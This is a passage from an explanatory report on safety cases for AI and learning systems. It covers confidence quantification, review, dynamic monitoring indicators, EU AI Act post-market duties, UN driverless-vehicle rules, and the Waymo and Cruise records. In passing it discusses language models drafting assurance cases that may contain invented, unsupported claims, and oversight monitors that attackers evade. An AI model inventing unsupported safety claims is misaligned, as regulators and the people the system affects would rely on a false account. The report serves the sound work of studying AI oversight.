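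Other doubts concern risks that nobody can yet describe. The paper works through part of a safety case for an AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The developer can't test for kinds of attack not yet invented, so it promises to detect any new kind within a day of its first use and to take the model offline within a week. But attackers try to avoid detection, and some succeed for a long time. Assurance 2.0 would let the developer accept a small remaining doubt after assessing the risk, but nobody can estimate the harm from an unknown attack. The paper suggests arguing instead that the wider system could absorb the damage, though that argument would need its own evidence.

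### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator with 40 resolved defeaters and 3 residual doubts might reasonably want a single number for how much to trust the conclusion. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods of calculating such a number. Most assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine these using probability theory or a related calculus. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example, then altered it to see whether the result still made sense.

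They found implausible results for 9 of the 12. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit the test. The first two rows below come from one method and the last from another.

| Change to the safety case | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that one of 21 hazards is gone turns out to be very poor | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| In that weakened case, the analyst relabels 19 of the hazards as one, with the same system and evidence | 0.77 | 0.08 |
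| Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90% | 86% |

The first result is dangerous because good evidence about 20 hazards obscures a possibly fatal problem with the last one. In the second, the score depends on how an analyst chose to divide the hazards. The third matters especially for learning systems, where the completeness of the hazard list is among the weakest parts of the argument. An assessor who is almost certain that the list is incomplete can't sensibly be 86% confident that the system is safe.

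Another method calculates trust in a hazard log from a questionnaire. The questions include whether the verifier is independent and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who work independently of each other and have a long record of incompetence. Their work could get a very high score because that record counts as information on their competence.

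Graydon and Holloway found no studies establishing that these cases are unusual and that the methods work well on average, though both may be true. They concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of these methods to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

Assurance 2.0 avoids the first problem, because an unresolved defeater blocks the conclusion however good the other evidence is. It calculates probabilities only once the logic is sound. Even then, the probabilities are hard to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* analysed a part of the cyberattack case that has seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each one. One component is a forecast that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that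 much confidence in it.

Overall confidence falls sharply when confidence in the components is lower. In the paper's illustration, the developer was 60% confident of detecting a new attack within a day, 90% confident of revising the safety case in time and 80% confident of the shutdown. Multiplying the figures for all seven components gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion, and adding up the doubts left none. Both calculations also penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim an author writes down adds a little doubt. A second argument for the same claim reduces doubt. If each of two arguments has a 10% chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%.

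The paper still recommends estimating the numbers, because doing so exposes weak points and helps a team decide which defeater to investigate first. A regulator can also use the figures to decide where to look, without treating the final percentage as a measurement.

### Would two reviewers agree?

If the numbers are unreliable, the decision depends on people's judgement, and researchers have rarely tested how consistent that judgement is. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale, then rated the same steps again. A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the kind of step. A difference of that size could change the outcome if approval requires "very high" rather than "high" confidence.

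The participants were students judging a handful of short examples, so experienced assessors might do better. The experimenters also compared the students' ratings with those from their own calculation method and found gaps of about the same size, but Graydon and Holloway report no comparison between students. They say researchers still need to show whether assessors agree with one another and whether high confidence in a safety case goes with fewer accidents later.

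There is also little evidence about how often real safety cases contain faulty reasoning, partly because companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson says that most of the published ones she has seen are incorrect. She is an expert, but she also openly opposes safety cases, and the published ones may not be typical.

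### Language models as authors and critics

Companies can now have a language model draft the safety case. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, had an AI agent write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire detection system under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The agent searched the manufacturer's documents and built claims, arguments and evidence from what it found. Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) referred to a document. The other 49 were also useful because they pointed to requirements that the manufacturer might not have documented.

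The 86% shows that a reader can trace the evidence, but not that the documents are right or support the claims. To check the support, Ikhwantri and colleagues trained a second model, which was correct 88% of the time on cases from an outside auditor's records. That test had at most 30 items, so one answer changes the score by at least three percentage points. The product's owner, who was hardly independent, rated the second model's explanations at about 3 out of 5.

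An earlier study suggests that machine-written cases are weakest in their evidence. In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025) had several models write cases for the same data protection requirements and counted the parts. The models produced the same number of main claims and nearly the same number of sub-claims, but their counts of evidence items differed by 2.9 on average. The models had apparently learned the form of an assurance case, but their cases varied most in the evidence offered to support it.

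Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes that fixed rules should check whatever the model drafts. A claim would enter the record only if it linked to approved evidence or was labelled as an assumption for a person to review. This would stop a model from inventing unsupported claims. Moghaddam has not yet tested the design in practice, and accepts that a link to evidence doesn't guarantee that the claim is correct. For example, the sentence "The test calls are a random sample of the centre's emergency calls" would pass the check if it linked to a genuine data report, even if that report described random sampling from an archive without the interpreted calls.

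Fluent drafts also make Ladkin's problem worse. A model can produce 300 plausible pages in an afternoon, but a reviewer still has to read them and can no longer take their length as a sign that anybody thought hard about the system. A provider that tells a model to argue for safety also gives it the one-sided task that worried Leveson.

Language models can also help find flaws in a safety case. Ikhwantri and colleagues mention tools such as *CoDefeater*, which suggest defeaters for engineers to investigate. Wrong suggestions waste some time, but a good one may reveal a serious flaw, so this is probably a safer use of a model than having it approve a case. Ikhwantri and colleagues also note that models acting as judges often give vague assessments because they don't have access to the technical background. More capable models should reason better about the documents they receive, but they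 can't find an archive that none of those documents mentions.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used a language model as a panel of experts. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played roles such as economist or policy analyst and estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters was right. For seven of them, the estimate was between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar results, which the paper presents as an advantage over human panels. But fifty copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported "medium confidence" would also be perfectly repeatable.

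### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to be independent of the people who want the system approved. If the provider chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer may lose future work by writing a harsh report. Formal independence isn't enough, since even the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. The reviewer should also write down possible defeaters before reading the provider's list, so that the review doesn't start from the provider's view of the system.

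A reviewer's access determines which defeaters she can find. If she sees only the written case, she can check its logic and notice unsupported assumptions. To discover the second archive, she would have to question the call centre's staff, search its records and run the tool on calls she chooses. A provider with good reasons for secrecy can let her do this on its premises.

A small team will usually review a safety case better than one person, because few people have all the expertise required. Reviewing the call-grading tool, for example, takes knowledge of emergency calls, statistics and machine learning. Wilkinson argues that the quality of a regulator's staff matters, and notes that British and Australian offshore regulators have had higher status and pay than American ones, at least in the past. A regulator that pays far less than the AI companies will struggle to hire people who can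 follow the companies' arguments.

Finally, the reviewer, or the authority she reports to, must be able to refuse approval and to take the time a proper review needs. Weak standards make refusal harder. In another message about confirmation bias, Ladkin criticises a route in IEC 61508, the main standard for safety-related electronics, that lets a supplier reuse software as "proven in use" on what he considers weak evidence. An assessor who wants more evidence has to explain to an impatient client why the standard isn't good enough. A rule that any unresolved defeater blocks approval would strengthen her position, because the provider would have to answer the objection before releasing the system.

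## What keeps a safety case valid after release?

A reviewer can resolve every defeater, approve the system, and still find a month later that the safety case is false. She judged one version of the call-grading tool, in one call centre, with that year's callers. The provider may since have retrained the model, and nobody has tested the new version on 3,000 emergencies. It may have connected the model to patients' medical records, so the tool can now grade a call using the wrong person's record. The centre may have started using the grades to decide which non-urgent callers the nurses ring first, a job the tool wasn't trained for. Or the world may have changed while the system stayed the same, as with the new drug that made familiar words a sign of an overdose.

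Staff habits also change. Handlers who notice that the tool reacts strongly to "chest pain" might start asking every caller about it. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) warn in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that wrong assumptions about how people interact with AI often lead to breakdowns.

Some of these changes are too small for anyone to notice. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes *practical drift*, in which people gradually use up a system's safety margin through trade-offs that look reasonable, while the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. A safeguard that should disengage the network when the network fails has worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). To clear the runway faster, the operator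 then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, and the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 operations.

Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones, which gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. After a similar update for obscured runway markings, the estimated chance of an aircraft running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the "low" risk category. When the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the approved level. It may reach that level before any aircraft has left the runway.

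Their calculation may understate the change because 32 of the 42 results come from before the operator relaxed the safeguard. The success rate in the 10 later results is only 60%.

### Tying claims to indicators

Engineers traditionally write a safety case to get a system approved and don't expect to change it much. On this view, an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with (Denney, Menzies and Pai, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, 2023). *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed an alternative, the *dynamic safety case*, which the provider keeps checking against data from use and revises when the data contradict it.

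In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli breaks the work of keeping a safety case valid into four steps: identify the doubtful points in the argument, monitor them, analyse the results and respond. Some responses can be automatic. For example, software could remove the part of the argument that depends on a failed assumption, or give an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls below a set level.

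Monitoring requires *safety indicators*, which Denney and Pai define as metrics with a threshold and an exposure (the period or number of uses over which to count). For example, "at most 2 failures in 10 operations" is an indicator. Without "in 10 operations", the limit could apply to a day or a decade.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, choose indicators by asking what could happen in use to defeat each part of the safety case. For a driverless car, one warning is triggered when the rate at which the car fails to detect pedestrians is 10% above the rate in testing. That rate would still meet the car's safety requirement, so the warning comes before the car breaches it. Somebody must be responsible for collecting the data, and must either explain why a warning doesn't matter or act on it, for instance by lowering the car's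 speed or taking the fleet off the road.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues adapted dynamic safety cases to the most advanced AI models, and Lee and colleagues build on such proposals by linking safety claims to live measurements. Diemert (2026) writes in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* that people increasingly see assurance cases as dynamic models to use throughout a system's life. But practical applications "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people.

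### Three indicators for the call-grading tool

| What the safety case relies on | Indicator and threshold | Owner | Action | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses at most 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls | 5 or more misses in 12 months, found by matching calls to hospital records | Medical director | Handlers check every non-urgent grade until the provider finds the cause | Eight weeks for the records, plus the time for misses to add up | Patients who recover or die at home |
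| The transcription software matches the tested version | Any unapproved version, or more than 6% unreliable transcripts in a week (4% in testing) | Centre's head of IT | Calls go to handlers while the provider reruns its tests | Minutes for the version; a week for the percentage | Confident errors; unannounced updates |
| The test calls are a fair sample of real ones | Any call of an untested kind in a monthly random sample of 500 | Provider's head of testing | Handlers take such calls until the provider has tested them | Up to several months for a rare kind | Familiar words with a new meaning |

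The first indicator is the closest to actual harm, but it is slow and imprecise. If misses occur independently at an average of *m* a year, the probability of exactly *k* in a year is

e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

A tool exactly at its limit averages 2 misses a year, and would reach the threshold of 5 by chance about one year in 20. A lower threshold would cause many false alarms. But if the miss rate tripled to 6 a year, the chance of counting 5 within the year would be only 71%, or 37% if hospital records revealed only two-thirds of the misses.

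The transcription indicator is much faster because nobody has to find out what happened to the patients. However, the software could turn "not breathing" into "now breathing" and rate the transcript as reliable. A supplier might also update the software without changing its version number. The centre could guard against both problems by playing the same 50 recordings through the software every night and comparing the transcripts with correct ones.

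The third indicator can miss untested kinds of call. If 1 call in 500 is of an untested kind, a monthly sample of 500 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and it takes three months of samples to raise that chance to 95%. The centre would receive about 50 such calls in that time. Reviewers may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar call when it is in the sample.

### Can an indicator reveal a hazard nobody listed?

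Counting missed emergencies can reveal a new cause of a harm the provider already measures. Interpreted calls originally caused 10 misses a year, so the count would probably have passed 5 in the first year, even though nobody had thought about interpreters. Staff would still have had to read the individual cases to find out what they had in common.

Monitoring can't reveal a kind of harm that no indicator measures. Suppose a woman rings about a minor injury and the tool correctly grades her call non-urgent. When the nurse rings back, her violent partner answers and learns that she asked for help. All three indicators stay below their thresholds because the tool missed no emergency, the transcript was accurate and the call resembled those in the test set.

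To find such hazards, a provider needs information that it didn't define in advance, such as complaints, staff reports and accounts of accidents elsewhere. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models tells companies to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Habli notes that, according to most theories of safety, accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find or analyse, or people give it low priority. In the call centre, a nurse may have mentioned the problem to a colleague months earlier. An open reporting channel helps only if someone can then add the hazard to the safety case.

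### When does the law require an update?

Article 72, in the EU AI Act's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* chapter, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Providers must include their plan for this *post-market monitoring* in the technical documentation. The three rows above could form the core of such a plan, but Article 72 doesn't set thresholds or require a link to a safety argument. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

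According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the monitoring and incident-reporting duties have applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. If that is right, providers of these systems must already monitor compliance with requirements that won't bind them until August 2028.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, under *Sharing of information on serious incidents*, requires a provider to report to the authorities once it establishes that its system caused a serious incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so. If someone died, suspecting that the system caused the death is enough to require a report. The outer deadline, which is 10 days for a death, runs from when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. If hospital records take eight weeks to arrive, a report could be on time and still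 reach the authorities more than nine weeks after the patient died. A provider that never matched calls to records might not become aware of the incident at all, so incident reporting depends on good monitoring.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, such as by retraining the tool after a death.

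Both duties depend on records. CEN's May 2026 draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Deleting the call recordings after a month would destroy evidence before the hospital records arrived.

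The draft also has a clause on events that may indicate a *substantial modification*, a term whose definition comes almost word for word from Article 3(23) of the Act. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements), and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new conformity assessment.

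Extending the call-grading tool to mental health crises would probably count, because that is a new purpose. An unplanned update to the transcription software would count only if it affected compliance, and the provider may have to retest the tool to find out whether it did. The new drug wouldn't count, since nothing in the system has changed. But the safety claim may still be false, and the provider has to rely on monitoring to discover that.

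For systems already on the market when the requirements start, the test in the Omnibus has different wording, "significant changes in their designs". The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a platform for exchange between EU parliaments.

Measure 7.6 of the code of practice comes closest to a dynamic safety case. A company must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the systemic risks. The measure gives these examples:

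- One of the conditions the company listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred.
- The model's abilities have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power in use.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

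A near miss at a competitor can therefore trigger an update, and so can a change in the world, even if the model stays the same. But the word "materially" lets the company decide that a worrying result doesn't count. It would have less discretion if it had set thresholds before seeing the data.

If a company deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. If something else triggers the update, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment. Companies must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

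### Changes approved in advance

A provider that retrains its tool every quarter could spend much of its time on new assessments. American medical device law offers a way to avoid this. Since 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

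The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices recommends that a change plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model to improve its accuracy, or to accept images from another brand of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer shouldn't release a planned change that fails the protocol's tests. It generally needs a new submission for a significant change outside the plan.

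Similarly, under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in its technical documentation. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. A provider could write that it will "improve the model as needed" and then treat almost any update as planned, unless an authority objected later.

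Approval in advance also changes the safety case, which must now show that any version that passes the protocol is safe enough. That depends on how well the protocol catches bad versions. Suppose the tool's provider retrains it every quarter and releases a version if it misses none of that quarter's 500 or so life-threatening calls. A version that misses 2 in 1,000 such calls, twice the limit, would pass 37% of the time. If all four versions in a year were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is 84%.

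### When updates come faster than reviews

If a review takes six weeks and the provider releases an update every four, reviewers will be more than four versions behind after a year. Waiting for each review would keep the safety case valid, but it could delay a fix for a dangerous fault. The provider could combine routine updates into fewer releases and release urgent fixes before review under tighter limits, such as having handlers check every non-urgent grade.

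The code doesn't make companies wait for the AI Office before releasing an updated model. A company has five business days after confirming an updated report to give the Office access to it, and can use the same extension of up to 15 business days as for a first report. With that extension, a company that updated its model every two weeks could submit the full report on one version after releasing the next.

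A small change to a system can affect much of its safety argument, so reviewing only what has changed may save time but miss some of the effects. New transcription software, for instance, affects the claims about test data, accuracy and monitoring. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect" and notes that standards demand revisions but give little advice on making them. Explicit links between claims and evidence help engineers trace these effects, but only where the safety case's original author recorded the dependence.

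The provider can also test more efficiently by comparing versions. Say it has five years of recordings that it hasn't used for training, with about 10,000 emergencies among 500,000 calls. It runs both versions on all of them, and doctors review only the calls that the old version graded urgent and the new one grades non-urgent. If none is an emergency, the provider can be 95% confident that the new version adds fewer than 0.3 misses per 1,000 emergencies, provided the recordings resemble future calls. For the new version to stay within the limit, the old version's miss rate must have been below it by at least that much.

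Comparing each version only with the one before can lead to practical drift. Ten updates could together add 3 misses per 1,000 emergencies even though every comparison looked reassuring. The provider should therefore also compare each new version with the one that passed the original tests.

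## What does the regulation of driverless vehicles show?

Driverless cars are learning systems that their makers keep updating. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted two matching sets of rules that make a safety case part of the approval process for fully self-driving vehicles. This is the fullest test so far of safety cases as legal evidence for a learning system, because regulators will be able to compare a manufacturer's safety arguments before release with how its cars then behave on the road.

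The forum held one vote under each of two older treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. This regulation is a template, and each country decides whether to make it national law.

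Regulation 185 is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. That is unlikely because everyone who voted in June was in favour.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules cover both robotaxis and private cars that drive themselves on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and poses no "unreasonable risk".

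The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, meaning its procedures for handling safety from development until the cars leave service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft template, says the system includes periodic internal and external audits. An auditor can check much of the system as a list of controls, for instance by confirming that someone investigates every crash. The safety case must then connect these procedures to a particular driving feature and its operating conditions, including where the car may drive, the weather and light, and the other road users.

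The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and each makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can run a dangerous scenario a million times, but only if somebody has thought of it. The University of York argues that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, because simulation is poorly suited to showing that a car can cope with unknown triggers. Road driving can reveal such triggers but, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out, it doesn't effectively cover rare incidents in complex situations. Track tests can check whether the simulator correctly predicted the car's behaviour. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for showing that simulation results are trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

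After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft template: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The cars must also record safety data, which matters when there is no human driver to describe a crash.

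The safety case doesn't replace the older rules for vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to driverless cars. A manufacturer therefore can't use an argument about overall safety to excuse bad brakes.

### Coverage instead of a pass mark

The rules set no maximum crash rate. Some requirements are absolute, such as one Sidley quotes that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No test can prove that a car will never cause one, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN meeting reports, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods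 and pass/fail criteria.

Comparing a driverless vehicle with a hypothetical human driver has practical advantages over setting a fixed crash rate or a fixed set of tests. A crash rate that is good for a city centre would be poor for an empty motorway, and a manufacturer could train its system to pass the tests without making it safer elsewhere. But Consumer Reports objects that the comparison is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. For example, suppose human drivers in a city average 3 injury crashes per million miles, and those who are sober, attentive and within the speed limit average 2. A robotaxi with 2.5 would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones. A regulator who hasn't settled how to measure careful driving could wrongly accept the comparison with the average driver.

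The regulation is more specific about the breadth of testing. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the manufacturer to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions the car is designed to operate in. Another paragraph requires assessors to check that the three kinds of testing together cover enough to support the claims. Tests must include normal driving, situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, faults in the car, and conditions at and beyond the edge of the ODD.

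"Reasonable coverage" is a more realistic requirement than a complete list, but a coverage percentage depends on how the manufacturer categorizes driving situations. Two kinds of weather, day and night, and five types of road make 20 combinations, and a company that tests all 20 can report 100% coverage. If an assessor adds ten types of road user, there are 200 combinations, and the same tests of the same car might cover only 120 of them, or 60%. The assessor therefore has to question the categories before looking at the percentage. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further and says that miles driven are not evidence. That claim does not appear in the paragraphs it quotes, which include real-world testing as part of the evidence.

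UN experts are drafting guidance that explains the safety case requirements with examples but adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first applicants could therefore submit their safety cases before the guidance is final.

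A description of operating conditions can easily leave something out. The draft's guidance on safety cases used the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows". *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records that WMG, an engineering group at the University of Warwick, proposed adding traffic density and types of moving object. Under the original wording, a manufacturer might not have noticed that a street newly full of electric scooters counted as a change.

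### An argument with a list of prompts

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is meant to reduce such omissions by combining a safety case with long lists of prompts. Its main author was Philip Koopman, whose work with William Widen on robotaxis came up earlier. The developer writes its own argument but has to consider the topics on the lists. It must address some of them in every safety case, and can leave out others if it explains why they don't apply.

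In response to a prompt, a company might have to explain how its car recognises people in wheelchairs, or what the car does when a fire crew waves it back. Unlike an item on a list of controls, a prompt doesn't prescribe the answer. One company might train its system to understand hand signals, while another has remote staff take over, but each has to show that its solution works. Prompts therefore let a company learn from other people's accidents without having to copy their designs.

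UL 4600 sets no crash rate either, and a hurried company could answer every prompt with a sentence and no evidence. The standard calls for an independent assessment, which is supposed to catch such answers. It also calls for measurements while the vehicle is in use, to show whether the assumptions in the argument still hold. UN Regulation 185 doesn't make UL 4600 compulsory, but a manufacturer could use the prompts to prepare its UN safety case.

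### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has published its method for writing a safety case but not the full case. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) divides hazards into those from the system's design, those from its driving behaviour and those that arise while the service is running. The company judges each software release against several criteria, so a good average crash rate alone can't justify a release.

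In November 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. Such outside scrutiny is valuable, but an audit of a programme mainly covers how the company builds and maintains its safety case. It is not an independent finding that the risk is acceptable, and outsiders still can't check the argument themselves.

They can check more of the crash record, because American companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used these reports to compare Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles on similar roads in the same places. The comparison covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported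 injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and its rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was 91% lower (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. With so few claims, the estimate is imprecise. If claims occur independently, two is consistent with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2, so the reduction could be anywhere from 72% to 99%, and even 72% would be a large improvement.

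Both studies had Waymo employees among their authors, though the crash reports come from a public database and an insurer has its own reasons to count claims correctly. A bigger limitation is that both compare Waymo with actual human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver. In 2022, Waymo made a comparison closer to that benchmark by simulating real fatal crashes with its system in place of the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The system avoided 75% of the collisions, while a model of a constantly attentive human avoided 62.5%. This result depends on the simulator and the model of the human.

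The record is less informative about deaths. Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and would have none about a quarter of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore have been weak evidence of a lower death rate. The miles also came from many versions of the software, so using them to predict the next version's safety assumes that no update made the car much less safe.

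Crash rates can also miss hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them, and the company issued a recall in December. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and some cars blocked the road. Neither problem would show up in a count of airbag deployments. A regulator would have learned more about the first problem from a list item such as "stops for school buses" than from another 10 million miles without a serious crash.

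### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then pulled over to clear the way for traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

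Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's car had a safeguard designed for that situation, but it activated when a pedestrian was under the car and moving was dangerous. An attentive human driver would have known they had hit a person and got out to look. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software no longer tracked her as a person.

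Road testing was unlikely to reveal this problem in time. Cruise told NHTSA that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such crash is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. An engineer could have found the problem much sooner by asking, for each manoeuvre the car makes after a crash, what would happen if a person were underneath. Prompts and systematic hazard analysis can lead engineers to ask this kind of question.

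Cruise's conduct after the crash damaged the company as much as the crash itself. Employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They tried to show regulators the full video, which poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing, but they didn't mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

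A safety case depends partly on the manufacturer's honesty. A missing hazard can be added in a day, but a regulator who catches the company hiding one has reason to doubt the rest of the document. Monitoring also depends on the company's honesty, since the company usually holds the recordings and decides what to send.

### Who can reject a safety case?

Under Regulation 185, a government approval authority reviews the safety case before anyone can sell the car. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls later. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases in such a system could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless an independent body assesses them. The United States voted for the UN template, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into law. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA is instead collecting comments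 until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

California fills part of this gap with permits. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, then applies to deploy its cars to the public, and a separate state commission decides whether it may charge passengers. Rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles first proposed in April 2025 call for applications for driverless permits to include a safety case. Staged permits also limit the harm an error in the safety case can do, because a company can find a hazard that the safety case missed when it has 50 cars, before it has 5,000.

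In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full system running in 2027. In its code of practice for trials, it already asks companies to write a safety case and publish a version of it. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information or to withhold information they require, which is the kind of conduct seen at Cruise. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly injured.

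### When one model does all the driving

Many driverless cars have separate software for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route, so engineers can make a safety argument about each part. Some newer systems use a single model for everything from the camera image to the steering. In October 2026, Japan told the UN drafting group that engineers can see little of how these "end-to-end" systems reach decisions, and struggle to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

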